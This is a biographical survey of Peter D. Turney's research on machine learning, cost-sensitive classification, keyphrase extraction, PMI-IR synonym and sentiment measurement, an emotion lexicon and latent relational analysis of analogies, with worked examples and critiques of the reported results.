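# Peter D. Turney: a career in machine learning, word meaning and analogy

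## From philosophy of science to machine learning, 1988 to 2000

Peter D. Turney is a Canadian scientist whose best-known programs use statistics on large bodies of text to measure the meaning of words, the opinion in a review and the similarity between analogies. He trained as a philosopher of science and spent most of the 1990s working on machine learning for engines, factories and medical tests.

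Turney earned his doctorate in philosophy at the University of Toronto in 1988. He worked at the National Research Council, the Canadian government's research organisation, from 1989 to 2014. He was also an adjunct professor of computer science at the University of Ottawa from 2004 to 2015. He worked at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence from 2015 to 2017, and in 2018 he became a research scholar of the Ronin Institute, an organisation for independent researchers. He edited the magazine *Canadian Artificial Intelligence* and, from 2006 to 2017, the wiki of the Association for Computational Linguistics. He also sat on the editorial boards of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* and *Computational Linguistics*.

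At the Council he worked in the Institute for Information Technology, its computing research arm, which took on practical problems from industry and other parts of government. This is why his early papers cover an odd mix of subjects.

### Why prefer the simpler curve?

Between 1989 and 1991 Turney published four papers in philosophy journals, on complexity, the form of scientific theories, Karl Popper's equation of simplicity with falsifiability, and curve fitting. The 1990 paper on curve fitting mattered most for his next work.

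Suppose a scientist has ten measurements and wants to find the law behind them. A polynomial with ten terms can pass through every point, but many scientists would still choose a straight line that misses most of them by a little. According to the paper's abstract on PhilArchive, an online philosophy archive, the usual view is that the best curve balances accuracy against simplicity, where a simpler curve has fewer parameters. But there was no commonly accepted reason for wanting simplicity, so it was unclear what justified choosing the line.

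Turney's answer was that simple curves are stable. He had already proposed this in his dissertation, *Inductive Inference and Stability* (1988), where stability is "the ability to resist damage due to random accidents". For a curve, the accident is noise, which makes the readings differ slightly if a scientist runs the same experiment twice. A curve with many terms follows the noise, so it shifts much more between the two runs than a straight line does.

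Turney, in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Error* (1994), takes the idea up directly, citing the 1990 paper and reworking a theorem from it. Cross-validation is the practice of fitting a model to one set of data, the training set, and scoring it on another, the testing set. Training error is the gap between the model and its own training data. Instability is the gap between the model fitted to one run of the experiment and the model fitted to a second run. The main theorem ties them together:

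expected testing error ≤ expected training error + expected instability

The short proof uses the triangle inequality. The distance from the first run's data to the second run's model is at most the training error (the distance from that data to the first run's model) plus the instability (the distance between the two models). Because the two runs are interchangeable, this distance has the same expected size as the testing error, so the expected testing error is at most the expected training error plus the expected instability.

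For linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of *r* terms, the expected squared errors add up exactly, and the expected squared instability is 2σ²*r*, where σ² is the variance of the noise. Each extra term therefore adds 2σ² to the expected squared instability, whatever the true curve looks like. The need to offset that increase with at least as large a gain in accuracy is the missing reason for preferring few parameters.

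Turney illustrates the trade-off between fit and stability with four data points. The squared training error is 0.2875 for a flat line, 0.1999 for a sloping line, 0.1491 for a parabola and zero for a cubic, while the penalty for instability rises from 2σ² to 8σ². The cubic has the lowest total of error and penalty when σ² is below about 0.048, and the flat line has the lowest above that. In discussing intermediate noise, Turney turns to the sloping line, but by his own figures it never has the lowest total.

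In linear regression, Turney's rule picks the same model as the Akaike information criterion, a standard statistical measure from the 1970s, though his derivation does not need the noise to follow a normal distribution. A more serious limit, which Turney states himself, is that the theory assumes the training and testing sets have the same inputs. Scientists usually want a law to hold at points nobody has measured yet, and the theorem does not cover those points. Philosophers still disagree about simplicity. Bonk (2023), in *Functionspaces, simplicity and curve fitting*, notes that some of them grant it only a pragmatic value or doubt the notion itself.

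A companion paper, *Theoretical Analyses of Cross-Validation Error and Voting in Instance-Based Learning* (1994), extends the theory to yes-or-no predictions. Turney returned to stability in *Bias and the Quantification of Stability* (1995), which describes process engineers who used decision trees (branching series of questions that end in a prediction) to find the causes of low yields on a manufacturing line. The engineers had good reason to think the causes were fairly constant, so they lost confidence in the trees when new batches of data produced radically different ones, even when the trees predicted well.

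Turney has a simple way to measure stability here. He splits the data in half, grows a tree from each half, generates thousands of artificial cases at random, and counts how often the two trees classify them the same way. The cases have to be artificial because real ones can hide a difference between the trees. If two measurements always rise together in the factory, a tree that uses one will give the same answers on real cases as a tree that uses the other. He concedes that a program that always gives the same answer scores perfectly, so stability matters only alongside accuracy. The note shares the concern of the 1990 paper but does not cite it, and its mathematics is new. It even lists how to measure stability in curve fitting as an open question, which is odd, since his 1994 theory contains such a measure.

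### Engines in warm and cold weather

A jet engine's readings vary with air temperature, and a diagnostic program can easily mistake that variation for a fault. Turney and Halasz worked on this problem in *Contextual Normalization Applied to Aircraft Gas Turbine Engine Diagnosis* (1993), using data from the Council's Engine Laboratory, which had funding from the Department of National Defence. The data came from one General Electric J85 engine in a test cell, run either healthy or with one of seven implanted faults, such as an anti-icing valve left on. Each of the 242 observations consisted of about 12,000 numbers gathered over 12 seconds of acceleration.

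A hand-written routine first boiled each observation down to about a hundred numbers, such as the height and timing of the peak in exhaust temperature. The program then corrected each number *v* for the weather *c* (air temperature, dew point, pressure and humidity):

corrected value = (*v* − μ(*c*)) / σ(*c*)

Here μ(*c*) is the expected reading for a healthy engine in that weather, and σ(*c*) is the expected spread. Both came from 16 healthy runs in varied conditions. In the better version, μ is a weighted average over the two healthy runs with the most similar weather, and σ comes from the six next most similar. A reading ends up far from zero only if it is unusual for the weather. To diagnose an engine, the program found the most similar run in a library of past cases and copied its label, a technique called instance-based learning.

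The test was hard because Turney and Halasz trained the program on data from one month and tested it on data from another, with half the data from a warm October and half from a much colder November. They did this because a technician may see a fault in winter that last appeared in summer. The program got 64.0% of the cases right. A version built on linear regression scored 51.7%, and always guessing "healthy" would have scored 32.2%. The weather correction accounts for a good part of the program's accuracy. *Exploiting Context When Learning to Classify*, a conference paper from the same year, reports that the correction raised the average score for instance-based learning from 42% to 55%.

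Unfortunately, the program's mistakes tended to be missed faults. It classified 54 of the 164 faulty runs as healthy. Turney and Halasz attributed most of these misses to faults so slight that technicians saw no effect on the engine. Without the 38 mildest cases, the score rose to 74.0%, but the program still missed 30 of the remaining 126 faulty runs. They also chose the program's settings based on scores from these same tests, which inflates the results somewhat, and all the data came from a single engine. They intended the program to give technicians first guesses, and the results look reasonable for that purpose.

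### ICET: when tests and mistakes cost money

Turney's *Cost-Sensitive Classification* (1995) introduced ICET (Inexpensive Classification with Expensive Tests, pronounced "iced tea"), by his account the first machine learning system to handle the cost of tests and the cost of errors together. Measuring a system by its percentage of correct answers counts every mistake equally and ignores the cost of tests, but a doctor has to consider both. If a test costs $10 and the worst possible error costs $5, there is no point in doing the test. If the error costs $10,000, even a weak test may be worth doing.

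The cost of a case is the price of the tests along its path through the decision tree, plus a penalty if the diagnosis is wrong. Laboratory results arrive later, so the doctor must order together every test that the rest of the tree might require. In the paper's worked example, a patient has a $5 test with an immediate result, then a $25 laboratory order, then a wrong diagnosis with a $50 penalty, for a total of $80.

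Finding the cheapest possible tree is computationally out of reach, so earlier programs picked one test at a time. One of them, EG2, picks the test with the highest value of

(2^Δ*I* − 1) / (*C* + 1)^ω

where Δ*I* is the information the test gives about the diagnosis, *C* is its price, and ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much price matters. This is short-sighted. EG2 may put off an expensive test by choosing several cheap ones, and then need the expensive one anyway.

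ICET uses EG2 but gives it made-up test prices instead of the real ones. A genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection, starts with 50 random lists of prices. For each list, EG2 grows a tree from half of the training data, and ICET calculates the tree's real average cost on the other half. The lists that produce the cheapest trees have the most offspring, with some mixing and mutation. After 20 generations, EG2 uses the best list to grow the final tree. The prices in that list may have no simple relation to what the tests really cost, because they serve only to correct for EG2's weaknesses.

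Turney compared five programs on five sets of medical data, with test prices based on information from the Ontario Ministry of Health. He expressed the results as a percentage of a "standard cost", roughly the bill for doing every test and then always guessing the most common diagnosis. With penalties for a wrong diagnosis ranging from $10 to $10,000, ICET averaged 49%, the three programs that consider only test prices averaged 58% to 61%, and C4.5, a standard program that ignores cost, averaged 77%. Over that full range, the margins of error for ICET and the programs closest to it overlap. ICET was clearly ahead when a mistake cost about as much as the tests, between $10 and $100, averaging 29% against 43% to 49% for the three programs that consider only test prices. ICET took about 23 minutes per run, and the others took about two seconds.

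When missing an illness cost eight times as much as a false alarm, ICET's advantage almost disappeared (39% of standard cost, against 40% for EG2). This counts against the medical use that motivates the paper because, as Turney acknowledges, missing an illness is usually the more expensive mistake in real life. He tentatively attributes the result to the rarity of sick patients in the data, which leaves ICET fewer examples to learn from.

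### Keyphrases

DBLP, a computer science bibliography, lists no journal or conference paper by Turney about text before 2000. That year he published *Learning Algorithms for Keyphrase Extraction*, on picking out the few phrases that summarize a document, like those that authors attach to journal articles. Turney treated this as another classification problem, in which a program decides whether each phrase in the document is a keyphrase. He tried C4.5 first, came to think that a purpose-built program would do better, and wrote GenEx.

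GenEx has the same two-part design as ICET. A genetic algorithm tunes a dozen numerical settings of a second program, Extractor, until the keyphrases it picks match those chosen by each document's authors as closely as possible. As Turney (2002) explains in *Mining the Web for Lexical Knowledge to Improve Keyphrase Extraction*, Extractor takes every run of one to three words with no punctuation or common word such as "the" inside it, strips the endings so that "computing" matches "computation", and scores each phrase by factors such as how often and how early it appears. About 50 training documents are enough for the tuning.

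When a user asks GenEx for seven phrases, about 20% of them match the author's list, which is similar to the agreement between two people doing the same job. A sample of 205 people judged 1,869 phrases from web pages, rating 62% "good" and 18% "bad" and leaving 20% unrated. Turney counts the unrated phrases as acceptable and arrives at 80%. Of the rated phrases alone, 78% were good. Turney (1999), in *Learning to Extract Keyphrases from Text*, also reports that GenEx did better than C4.5 and than the keyphrase functions in two commercial products, Microsoft's Word 97 and Verity's Search 97.

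None of those scores depends on what a phrase means or what other phrases it belongs with. By 2001 Turney had a way to address this, PMI-IR, which estimates how strongly two words are associated from the number of pages a search engine reports. In the 2002 report he applied it to keyphrases, adding counts from about 350 million web pages to Kea, a program similar to GenEx. When Kea was trained on computer science papers and tested on physics papers, the version with web counts did best.

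### Words as rows of numbers

The engine runs, patients and journal articles all came with the right answers, because somebody had implanted the fault, made the diagnosis or chosen the phrase, but the 350 million web pages had no such labels. Learning from data that no person has labelled with the right answers is called *unsupervised learning*. For word meaning, it uses *co-occurrence*, the appearance of two words in the same document or within a few words of each other. An invented example shows how useful simple counts can be. The middle columns give the number of times each word appears in three short texts.

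| Word | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Row after compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| physician | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| hospital | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2, 2, 0 |
| guitar | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0, 0, 3 |

Each row of counts is a *vector*, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. "Doctor" is (2, 0, 0). A table of such word vectors is a *vector space model*, and the usual measure of closeness is the *cosine* of the angle between two arrows. The cosine is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two rows, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. For "doctor" and "hospital" that is 4 / (2 × 2.83), or 0.71. With counts like these, a cosine of 1 means that the arrows point in the same direction, and 0 means that the rows have nothing in common. Because the cosine ignores length, a rare word can still be close to a frequent one.

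"Doctor" and "physician" have a cosine of 0 because no text here uses both. But both appear with "hospital", and a reader would guess from that alone that they are related. *Singular value decomposition* (SVD) recovers this kind of indirect link. It rewrites the table as a sum of simple patterns, each with a weight for how much of the table it accounts for. This table has three patterns. The one with the largest weight (3.46) combines texts 1 and 2 into a single topic, the next (weight 3) is text 3 by itself, and the one with the smallest weight (2) is the contrast between texts 1 and 2. The last column shows the sum of the first two patterns, without the third. "Doctor" and "physician" now have identical rows and a cosine of 1.

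*Latent semantic analysis* (LSA) applies this procedure to many thousands of words and texts, typically keeping a few hundred patterns. The compression fills gaps that exist only because no author happened to use two words together, and it smooths out accidents in the counts. It can also blur differences in meaning. In the compressed table, "doctor" and "hospital" have a cosine of 1 as well, though they are not synonyms.

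## Measuring word meaning and opinion with a search engine, 2001 to 2003

Turney (2001) introduced PMI-IR in *Mining the Web for Synonyms* as a way to recognise synonyms. Unlike LSA, PMI-IR needs no compressed table. It relies on the size of the web to make up for the gaps in any one text.

### Synonyms from page counts

*Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) is the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than they would if they were independent:

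PMI(*a*, *b*) = log₂ [ p(*a* and *b*) / (p(*a*) × p(*b*)) ]

Here p(*a*) is the probability of finding *a* in a passage, and p(*a* and *b*) is the probability of finding both words. For unrelated words, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal and PMI is 0. If a pair turns up four times as often as chance predicts, PMI is 2. Turney took the measure from earlier work by Church and Hanks. He thought the main new element was the use of a search engine to supply the probabilities. The "IR" stands for information retrieval, the field that search engines come from.

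In a synonym test, the program has to pick the closest match to a problem word from four choices. Since it only needs to rank them, it can drop the logarithm, which does not change the order, and p(problem), which is the same for every choice. That leaves a ratio of page counts:

score(choice) = pages with both words / pages with the choice

Turney used the search engine AltaVista, which had an operator called NEAR that found words within ten words of each other. One question from the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL) asks for the best match to "levied":

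| Choice | Pages with the choice near "levied" | Pages with the choice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| imposed | 2,299 | 1,147,535 | 0.0020 |
| believed | 80 | 2,246,982 | 0.000036 |
| requested | 216 | 7,457,552 | 0.000029 |
| correlated | 3 | 296,631 | 0.000010 |

"Imposed" scores highest by a wide margin. "Requested" appears near "levied" on more pages than "believed" does, but "requested" is a much more common word, so it ranks lower. Turney left out pages with "not" close to the words in question because opposites also tend to appear near each other, and "big" might otherwise match "small" as well as it matches "large".

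PMI-IR got 59 of 80 TOEFL questions right, compared with 51.5 for LSA and 51.6 for the average applicant to US colleges from a non-English-speaking country. It also got 37 of 50 questions for students of English as a second language (ESL) right. The ESL questions gave each word in a sentence because the right answer could depend on context. For example, in a sentence about farmers who "tap" maple syrup, "tap" means "drain" rather than "knock". To use the context, the program picked the word in the sentence most strongly associated with the word being tested, such as "syrup" for "tap", and counted only pages that also contained it. Without this step it got 33 right.

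The test does not show that PMI is a better measure than LSA. LSA had learned from about 30,000 encyclopedia articles, a tiny fraction of AltaVista's text. It also counted words as occurring together if they were anywhere in the same article, while NEAR required them to be within ten words of each other. When Turney counted words as occurring together anywhere on a page, PMI-IR dropped to 50 correct answers, slightly below LSA. He stated both problems himself and suspected that his program succeeded by "brute force". LSA's developers had guessed that PMI would score only about 37% if it used LSA's encyclopedia text, and he found this plausible. The ESL questions do not help with the comparison either, because he had no LSA score for them.

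### Thumbs up or thumbs down

Turney next used the same counts to measure opinion. A Google search for travel reviews of Akumal, in Mexico, returned about 5,000 matches, and he wanted search engines to show how many recommended the place. His *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?* (2002) describes a program that sorts reviews in three steps.

First, it extracts pairs of neighbouring words in which one is an adjective or adverb and the other provides context. An adjective alone can mislead, since "unpredictable" is a criticism of a car's steering but may be praise for a film's plot.

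Second, it gives each phrase a *semantic orientation*, a number that says how favourable or unfavourable it is:

SO(phrase) = PMI(phrase, "excellent") − PMI(phrase, "poor")

Turney chose these two words because five-star rating systems often use them for the top and bottom scores. In terms of page counts, the formula becomes

SO(phrase) = log₂ [ (pages with phrase near "excellent" × pages with "poor") / (pages with phrase near "poor" × pages with "excellent") ]

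The phrase's own frequency cancels out. The program adds 0.01 to the counts to avoid dividing by zero, and skips a phrase if it appears near each of the two reference words on fewer than four pages.

Third, the program averages the scores and classifies the review as a recommendation if the average is above zero.

The program extracted 17 phrases from a negative review of the Bank of America. "Unethical practices" scored −8.484, "low funds" −6.843 and "virtual monopoly" −2.050, while "direct deposits" scored +5.771. The average score was −1.218, so the program correctly classified the review as negative. Some of the phrases have little to do with banking ("old man" scored −2.566), but averaging limits the effect of a few such phrases.

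Turney tested the program on 410 reviews from Epinions, a website where anyone could post a review, and excluded that site from his searches. The program's verdict matched the reviewer's 74% of the time, while always guessing "recommended" would have scored 59%. Accuracy was 84% for cars, 80% for banks, 71% for travel destinations and 66% for films. Half of the film reviews were positive, so the same guess would have scored 50% on them.

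With films, the program's most common mistake was to classify a favourable review as unfavourable. One five-star review of *The Matrix* praised an actor for making his character seem "even more evil", and "more evil" scored −4.384. Turney tried adding a constant to every film score, in case unpleasant scenes were pulling them all down. This did not help, apparently because bad reviews also describe pleasant things, like the "blue skies" in a lukewarm review of *Pearl Harbor*. His explanation was that good parts usually add up to a good car or a good bank, but not necessarily to a good film. He thought the same was true of holidays, where good beaches are not enough, and the program got only 64% on Cancun. Its 81% on Puerto Vallarta, another Mexican beach resort, fits his explanation poorly, although that figure comes from only 36 reviews.

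A program that learns from labelled reviews can do better on films. In *Thumbs up?*, Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan (2002) trained three standard learning methods on film reviews that came with ratings, using 700 positive and 700 negative reviews. The best result, 82.9%, came from a program that looked only at which single words were present. That is 17 points above Turney's 66%, a large gap even though the two results are not directly comparable. The reviews were different, and Pang and colleagues left out neutral ones, while some of Turney's had three stars.

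Their programs that used only adjectives scored 75% to 78%, while those that used the same number of frequent words of all kinds scored 80% to 81%. This suggests that some of the useful evidence lies outside the adjectives that Turney's phrases are mostly built around. Choosing words by intuition worked less well. Two graduate students listed words that they expected to signal a good or bad film, and counting those words gave only 58% and 64%. Turney's program did about as well as the better list without anyone choosing words for films.

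### Fourteen words of praise and blame

The review test measures only the average of many scores, which can be right even when many of the scores are wrong. Turney and Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Rutgers University, therefore tested single words in *Measuring Praise and Criticism* (2003). They replaced "excellent" and "poor" with seven positive words (good, nice, excellent, positive, fortunate, correct and superior) and seven negative words (bad, nasty, poor, negative, unfortunate, wrong and inferior). A word's score is the sum of its associations with the positive words minus the sum of its associations with the negative words.

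The 3,596 test words came from the General Inquirer, a hand-labelled word list begun in the 1960s. The method classified 82.8% of them correctly, compared with 55% for always guessing "negative". Stronger scores were more reliable. Accuracy rose to 90.7% when the program abstained on the quarter of the words with the weakest scores, and to 95.5% when it classified only the half with the strongest.

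The paper also compares PMI and LSA on the same text, which was not done in the synonym test. The text was the TASA corpus, a collection of novels, newspaper articles and other reading material for students.

| Text | Measure | Accuracy, all words | Accuracy, strongest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| AltaVista, about 100 billion words | PMI | 82.8% | 95.5% |
| AltaVista, Canadian sites, about 2 billion words | PMI | 76.1% | 87.3% |
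| TASA, about 10 million words | PMI | 61.3% | 47.3% |
| TASA, about 10 million words | LSA | 65.3% | 75.6% |

So LSA made better use of a small collection of text. The ten-word window and the 0.01 added to each count were poorly suited to TASA, which put PMI at a disadvantage. But Turney and Littman report that PMI still did worse than LSA even with a window of 1,000 words. They thought LSA might also do better on web-sized text, but nobody had yet managed to run it on that much. PMI needed little enough computation to run on the largest collection available.

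Recchia and Nulty (2017) later modified PMI in *Improving a Fundamental Measure of Lexical Association*. They gave less weight to pairs involving rare words and counted every joint occurrence of two words, rather than every text that contained both. With these changes, PMI did better than word embeddings, a newer kind of word vector, run at their default settings. A search engine's page counts could not have supported the second change, because a page counts once however often the pair appears on it.

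The 82.8% accuracy depends on choosing the fourteen words carefully. Turney and Littman swapped them for other words from the General Inquirer with the same labels and similar frequencies, such as "commission" for "excellent" and "pick" for "poor", and accuracy fell sharply. The meanings of the new words depend more on context. For example, "pick" is negative only in phrases like "pick on your brother". The test was also somewhat easier than real use, because they left out words that the General Inquirer lists as both positive and negative, such as "mind". Scoring words one at a time can also miss sarcasm. When one reviewer compared using the Bank of America to having a stranger's warm, sweaty hands in your pockets, the method rated the sentence as positive because "warm" outweighed the other words.

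### The loss of NEAR

In a footnote to the 2002 paper, Turney wrote that this line of research "depends on the good will of the major search engines". Scoring the 3,596 words took 50,344 queries and about 70 hours, because he and Littman paused for five seconds between queries as a courtesy to AltaVista. The method depended especially on the NEAR operator. Replacing it with AND, which finds two words anywhere on the same page, lowered the score on the TOEFL questions by ten percentage points and clearly reduced accuracy on the General Inquirer words.

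AltaVista had dropped the NEAR operator by 2006. Taboada, Anthony and Voll (2006), in *Methods for Creating Semantic Orientation Dictionaries*, had collected scores for 1,719 adjectives while NEAR still worked, and then tried to reproduce them with AND on Google. Of the 521 adjectives that were also in the General Inquirer, the old scores had the right sign for 68% and the new ones for 47%. The researchers had also changed the search engine, so the switch to AND may not explain the whole drop.

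Google's counts were also unstable. Taboada and colleagues scored the same 20 adjectives on eight days. The score for "flimsy" ranged from −2.5 to −9.4, and the score for "solid" went from slightly positive to clearly negative. Turney and Littman, by contrast, had found AltaVista steady enough to repeat their experiments over several months. Taboada and colleagues concluded that a fixed collection of text might be a better source than a live search engine.

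Their results for whole reviews were poor even with NEAR. Averaging the scores of the adjectives in each review classified 53% of 400 Epinions reviews correctly with the old scores and 50% with the new ones. Accuracy was 64% with the scores that Turney and Littman had calculated for the General Inquirer words. Many of the adjectives in the first list, such as "Asian" and "auxiliary", express no opinion, and including them probably just added noise.

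### An emotion lexicon at four cents a word

Turney later took the opposite approach. He and Saif Mohammad, a colleague at the National Research Council, built a word list by paying people to label the words. By 2010 this had become cheap through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. Mohammad and Turney (2013), in *Crowdsourcing a Word–Emotion Association Lexicon*, used it to link words to eight emotions: joy, sadness, anger, fear, trust, disgust, surprise and anticipation. The workers also rated how positive and how negative each word was.

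Five people rated each term for four cents apiece, or about $2.40 an hour. Before answering any questions about emotions, they had to pick the word closest in meaning to the term. For "startle", the choices were "automobile", "shake", "honesty" and "entertain". Someone clicking at random would get this wrong three times out of four. Mohammad and Turney threw out a worker's answers for a term if the worker picked the wrong word, and all of the worker's answers if the worker failed more than a third of these checks. The word-choice question also showed workers which sense of an ambiguous word to rate, without a long definition.

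The check was sometimes faulty. For 1,045 terms, at least three of the five workers disagreed with the answer taken from the thesaurus, so Mohammad and Turney dropped the question and paid everyone anyway. They also removed 111 workers whose emotion ratings differed too much from the majority's. Of the original 10,170 terms, 8,883 ended up with at least three valid sets of answers, from about 2,200 people. The project cost about $2,100.

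The wording of the questions also affected how often workers agreed. In a pilot with about 2,100 terms, all five workers agreed 61% of the time when asked whether a word was "associated" with an emotion, but only 56% of the time when asked whether it "evokes" the emotion. Mohammad and Turney suspected that "evokes" led people to think of their own experiences, and they used "associated" from then on.

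Even so, agreement on emotions was weak. Most words have no link to most emotions, so people often agree by chance. A statistic called kappa corrects for this, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.29 for the eight emotions, and was only 0.14 for anticipation and 0.18 for surprise. For negative words it was 0.62. Mohammad and Turney argue that kappa can be too low when one answer is much more common than the others. But they calculated it after removing the workers who disagreed most with the majority, which raises it. A single entry is therefore not very reliable, and they advise using the entries with high agreement or averaging over many words.

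They proposed uses such as spotting angry customers on the phone and tracing emotions through novels. In 2011, Mohammad and Yang described an extended version that covers more than 24,000 word senses.

### Can a computer judge a teddy bear's name?

In 2001, soon after the synonym test, Turney used PMI-IR in a philosophical argument. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Robert French had argued that a machine could not pass a rigorous version of this test unless it had experienced the world as people do, because the judge could ask "subcognitive" questions, which draw on associations that people pick up over a lifetime without noticing. In one of his examples, the judge asks for a rating from 1 to 10 of "Flugly" as a name for a glamorous Hollywood actress, for an accountant in a W.C. Fields film, and for a child's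 teddy bear. French expected people to find it awful for the actress, good for the accountant and perfect for the bear.

Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, replied that much of this knowledge can be found in text. He translated each question into search queries by hand. For "Flugly" he looked for capitalised words beginning with "Flu", and counted how often they appeared near "actress" on pages that also had the word "glamorous", near "accountant" on pages with "movie", and near "bear" on pages with "teddy". The proportions were 1 in 12,216 for the actress, 4 in 21,682 for the accountant and 421 in 508,833 for the bear. He stretched these to fit the scale, with the lowest at 1 and the highest at 10, which put the accountant at 2. To avoid adjusting the queries until he liked the answers, he fixed every step in advance and allowed himself one try per question.

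The order matches French's, but the evidence is weak. The single page for the actress was about an advertising campaign by milk processors, and matched because it contained the word "Fluid". The accountant's score of 2 is also far from "good". And because the scale always gives the best option a 10, one name would have scored 10 even if all three were terrible.

The other answers are similarly mixed. As musical instruments, banana peels got 1, radios 4 and coconut shells 10. The order is sensible, but the 10 for coconut shells was based on five pages. For smells, the program compared how strongly each phrase was associated with "nice" and with "bad". The ocean got 7, based on hundreds of pages. Newly cut grass got 10 from a single page, and a wet bath towel and a hospital corridor both got 5 by default, because no page gave any evidence.

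Turney reported that an informal survey found the answers human-like and that French seemed to agree, but he admitted that a proper survey would have been more convincing. A more serious objection is that he wrote the queries himself and may have drawn on associations that the machine was supposed to lack. He replied that French's argument concerns only subcognitive knowledge, so he could assume a machine that could already do the conscious reasoning, and that as far as he could tell, his choices involved only that kind of reasoning. Choosing "Flu" as the pattern does look mechanical, since it was the most general one that AltaVista allowed. It is less clear that he used only conscious reasoning when he decided that people judge an instrument by how familiar it is.

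French claimed that this could not be done at all, so even a rough success counts against his claim. Answering eleven questions with hand-written queries falls far short of passing a Turing test, but it shows that a program with no body can recover some of these associations from text. *Self-recognition in conversational agents*, a 2020 paper on chatbots, still presents PMI-IR as an objection to French's claim.

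Turney did agree with French's broader point that the Turing test is too strong because it demands a specifically human kind of intelligence. A truly alien mind would fail it, and he thought building one would be much more exciting.

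## Analogy and the statistics of meaning, 2003 to 2014

PMI-IR measures how strongly two words are associated. An analogy such as "mason is to stone as carpenter is to wood" instead compares two relations, since a mason works with stone and a carpenter works with wood. Turney spent much of the next decade looking for ways to measure how similar two relations are.

Cognitive scientists already had names for the two kinds of similarity. *Attributional similarity* is likeness between two words, such as "mason" and "carpenter", which both name artisans. *Relational similarity* is likeness between the relations in two word pairs, such as mason:stone and carpenter:wood.

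The second kind of similarity does not reduce to the first. Mason:stone is analogous to carpenter:wood, and the words are also alike, since masons resemble carpenters and stone resembles wood. But glass resembles clay too, in that artisans use both, and mason:glass is still nothing like carpenter:clay. Pairs can also be analogous when their words are not very similar. In *Similarity of Semantic Relations* (2006), Turney gives the example of traffic:street and water:riverbed. Traffic is not much like water, but the analogy is good enough to underlie several mathematical theories of traffic flow.

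Turney tested the shortcut on 374 analogy questions of the kind used in the SAT, a US college entrance exam. In each question, the test-taker is given a word pair and must choose the most analogous of five other pairs. Turney scored each choice by averaging two similarities, one between the pairs' first words and one between their second words. The best of six similarity measures, his own PMI-IR, got 35% right, compared with 20% for random guessing.

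### Sixty-four ways to join two words

Turney and Michael Littman had already done better by looking at the words that connect each pair. In *Corpus-based Learning of Analogies and Semantic Relations* (2005), they listed 64 joining terms, such as "of", "for" and "to". Putting each term between the two words, in both orders, gives 128 phrases. Their program used AltaVista to count the pages containing each phrase and took the logarithm of each count, which produced a vector of 128 numbers for the pair. It then chose the answer whose vector had the highest cosine with the question pair's vector.

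The method answered 47% of the questions correctly. It had first appeared in 2003 as one of thirteen modules in a larger system, and removing it lowered that system's accuracy from 45% to 37%. The method also produced some good analogies of its own, such as tourniquet:bleeding and antidote:poisoning.

Around April 2004 AltaVista removed its advanced search operators and banned automated queries. Turney switched to a local search engine from the University of Waterloo, which covered about 50 billion words from mostly academic websites. That was a tenth of the text he had searched through AltaVista, and the two words in many pairs never appeared together in it. The first system had to skip 34 questions, and its score fell to 38.5%.

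### Latent relational analysis

Turney's answer was *latent relational analysis* (LRA), which he introduced in *Measuring Semantic Similarity by Latent Relational Analysis* (2005). LRA automatically finds phrases that join the two words in a pair, and it substitutes similar words when a pair is rare. One of the SAT questions asks which pair is most like quart:volume, and the right answer is mile:distance.

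LRA first looks up the ten words most similar to "quart" and the ten most similar to "volume" in an automatically generated thesaurus. Replacing one word at a time gives 20 alternative pairs. LRA keeps the three pairs whose words appear together most often in short phrases, here liter:volume, gallon:volume and pumping:volume, though the last is a poor substitute.

Next, LRA searches for every phrase of three to five words that starts with one word of a pair and ends with the other. For quart:volume it finds "quarts in volume" and "volume of milk in quarts", among others. It turns each phrase into patterns by replacing some, all or none of the middle words with wildcards. A five-word phrase has three middle words, so it yields eight patterns. LRA keeps the 4,000 patterns, out of millions, that occur with the most pairs.

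These go into a table with a row for each word pair and a column for each pattern. Because every pattern can run in either direction, there are 8,000 columns. For the SAT questions the table had 17,232 rows, and about 94% of the cells were empty. LRA replaces each count *x* with

(1 − *H* / log *m*) × log(*x* + 1)

where *m* is the number of rows and *H* is the entropy of the column, a measure of how evenly the pattern is spread over the pairs. A pattern that occurs equally often with every pair gets a weight of 0, because it cannot help to tell relations apart. One that occurs with a single pair gets a weight of 1. SVD then compresses the 8,000 columns to 300.

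To compare two pairs, LRA takes four versions of each (the original and three alternatives) and calculates the 16 cosines between them. It drops every cosine below that of the original pairs, on the assumption that a lower value means a substitution has changed the meaning, and averages the rest. The original cosine for quart:volume and mile:distance is 0.525. Ten of the 16 combinations reach that level, the highest being gallon:volume and mile:length at 0.781, and their average is 0.677. All four combinations with "pumping", a bad substitute, are below 0.525 and so don't affect the average.

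| Choice | Cosine of the original pairs | LRA's final score |
|---|---|---|
| day:night | 0.327 | 0.374 |
| mile:distance | 0.525 | 0.677 |
| decade:century | 0.327 | 0.389 |
| friction:heat | 0.336 | 0.428 |
| part:whole | 0.330 | 0.370 |

LRA answered 210 of the 374 questions correctly, or 56%, and skipped four. The run took almost nine days, more than half of it spent searching for phrases on a cluster of 16 processors.

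Turney removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Without the similar words and SVD, LRA still scored 47.6%, nine points above the first system on the same text, so the automatic patterns were a clear improvement. They included nearly all of the 64 hand-written terms, so they seem to have helped because there were more of them. The score fell to 49.5% without the similar words alone and to 52.9% without SVD alone. The second drop was small enough to be due to chance, so SVD, the "latent" part of latent relational analysis, has the weakest evidence behind it. When LRA averaged all 16 cosines instead of dropping the low ones, it scored only 40.4%.

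The rows are hard to interpret. Turney had hoped that the strongest pattern for ostrich:bird would be "is the largest", but he did not find a pattern that clear. LRA needed about 300 patterns per pair to come close to its full score, and it scored 30.5% with only the strongest one.

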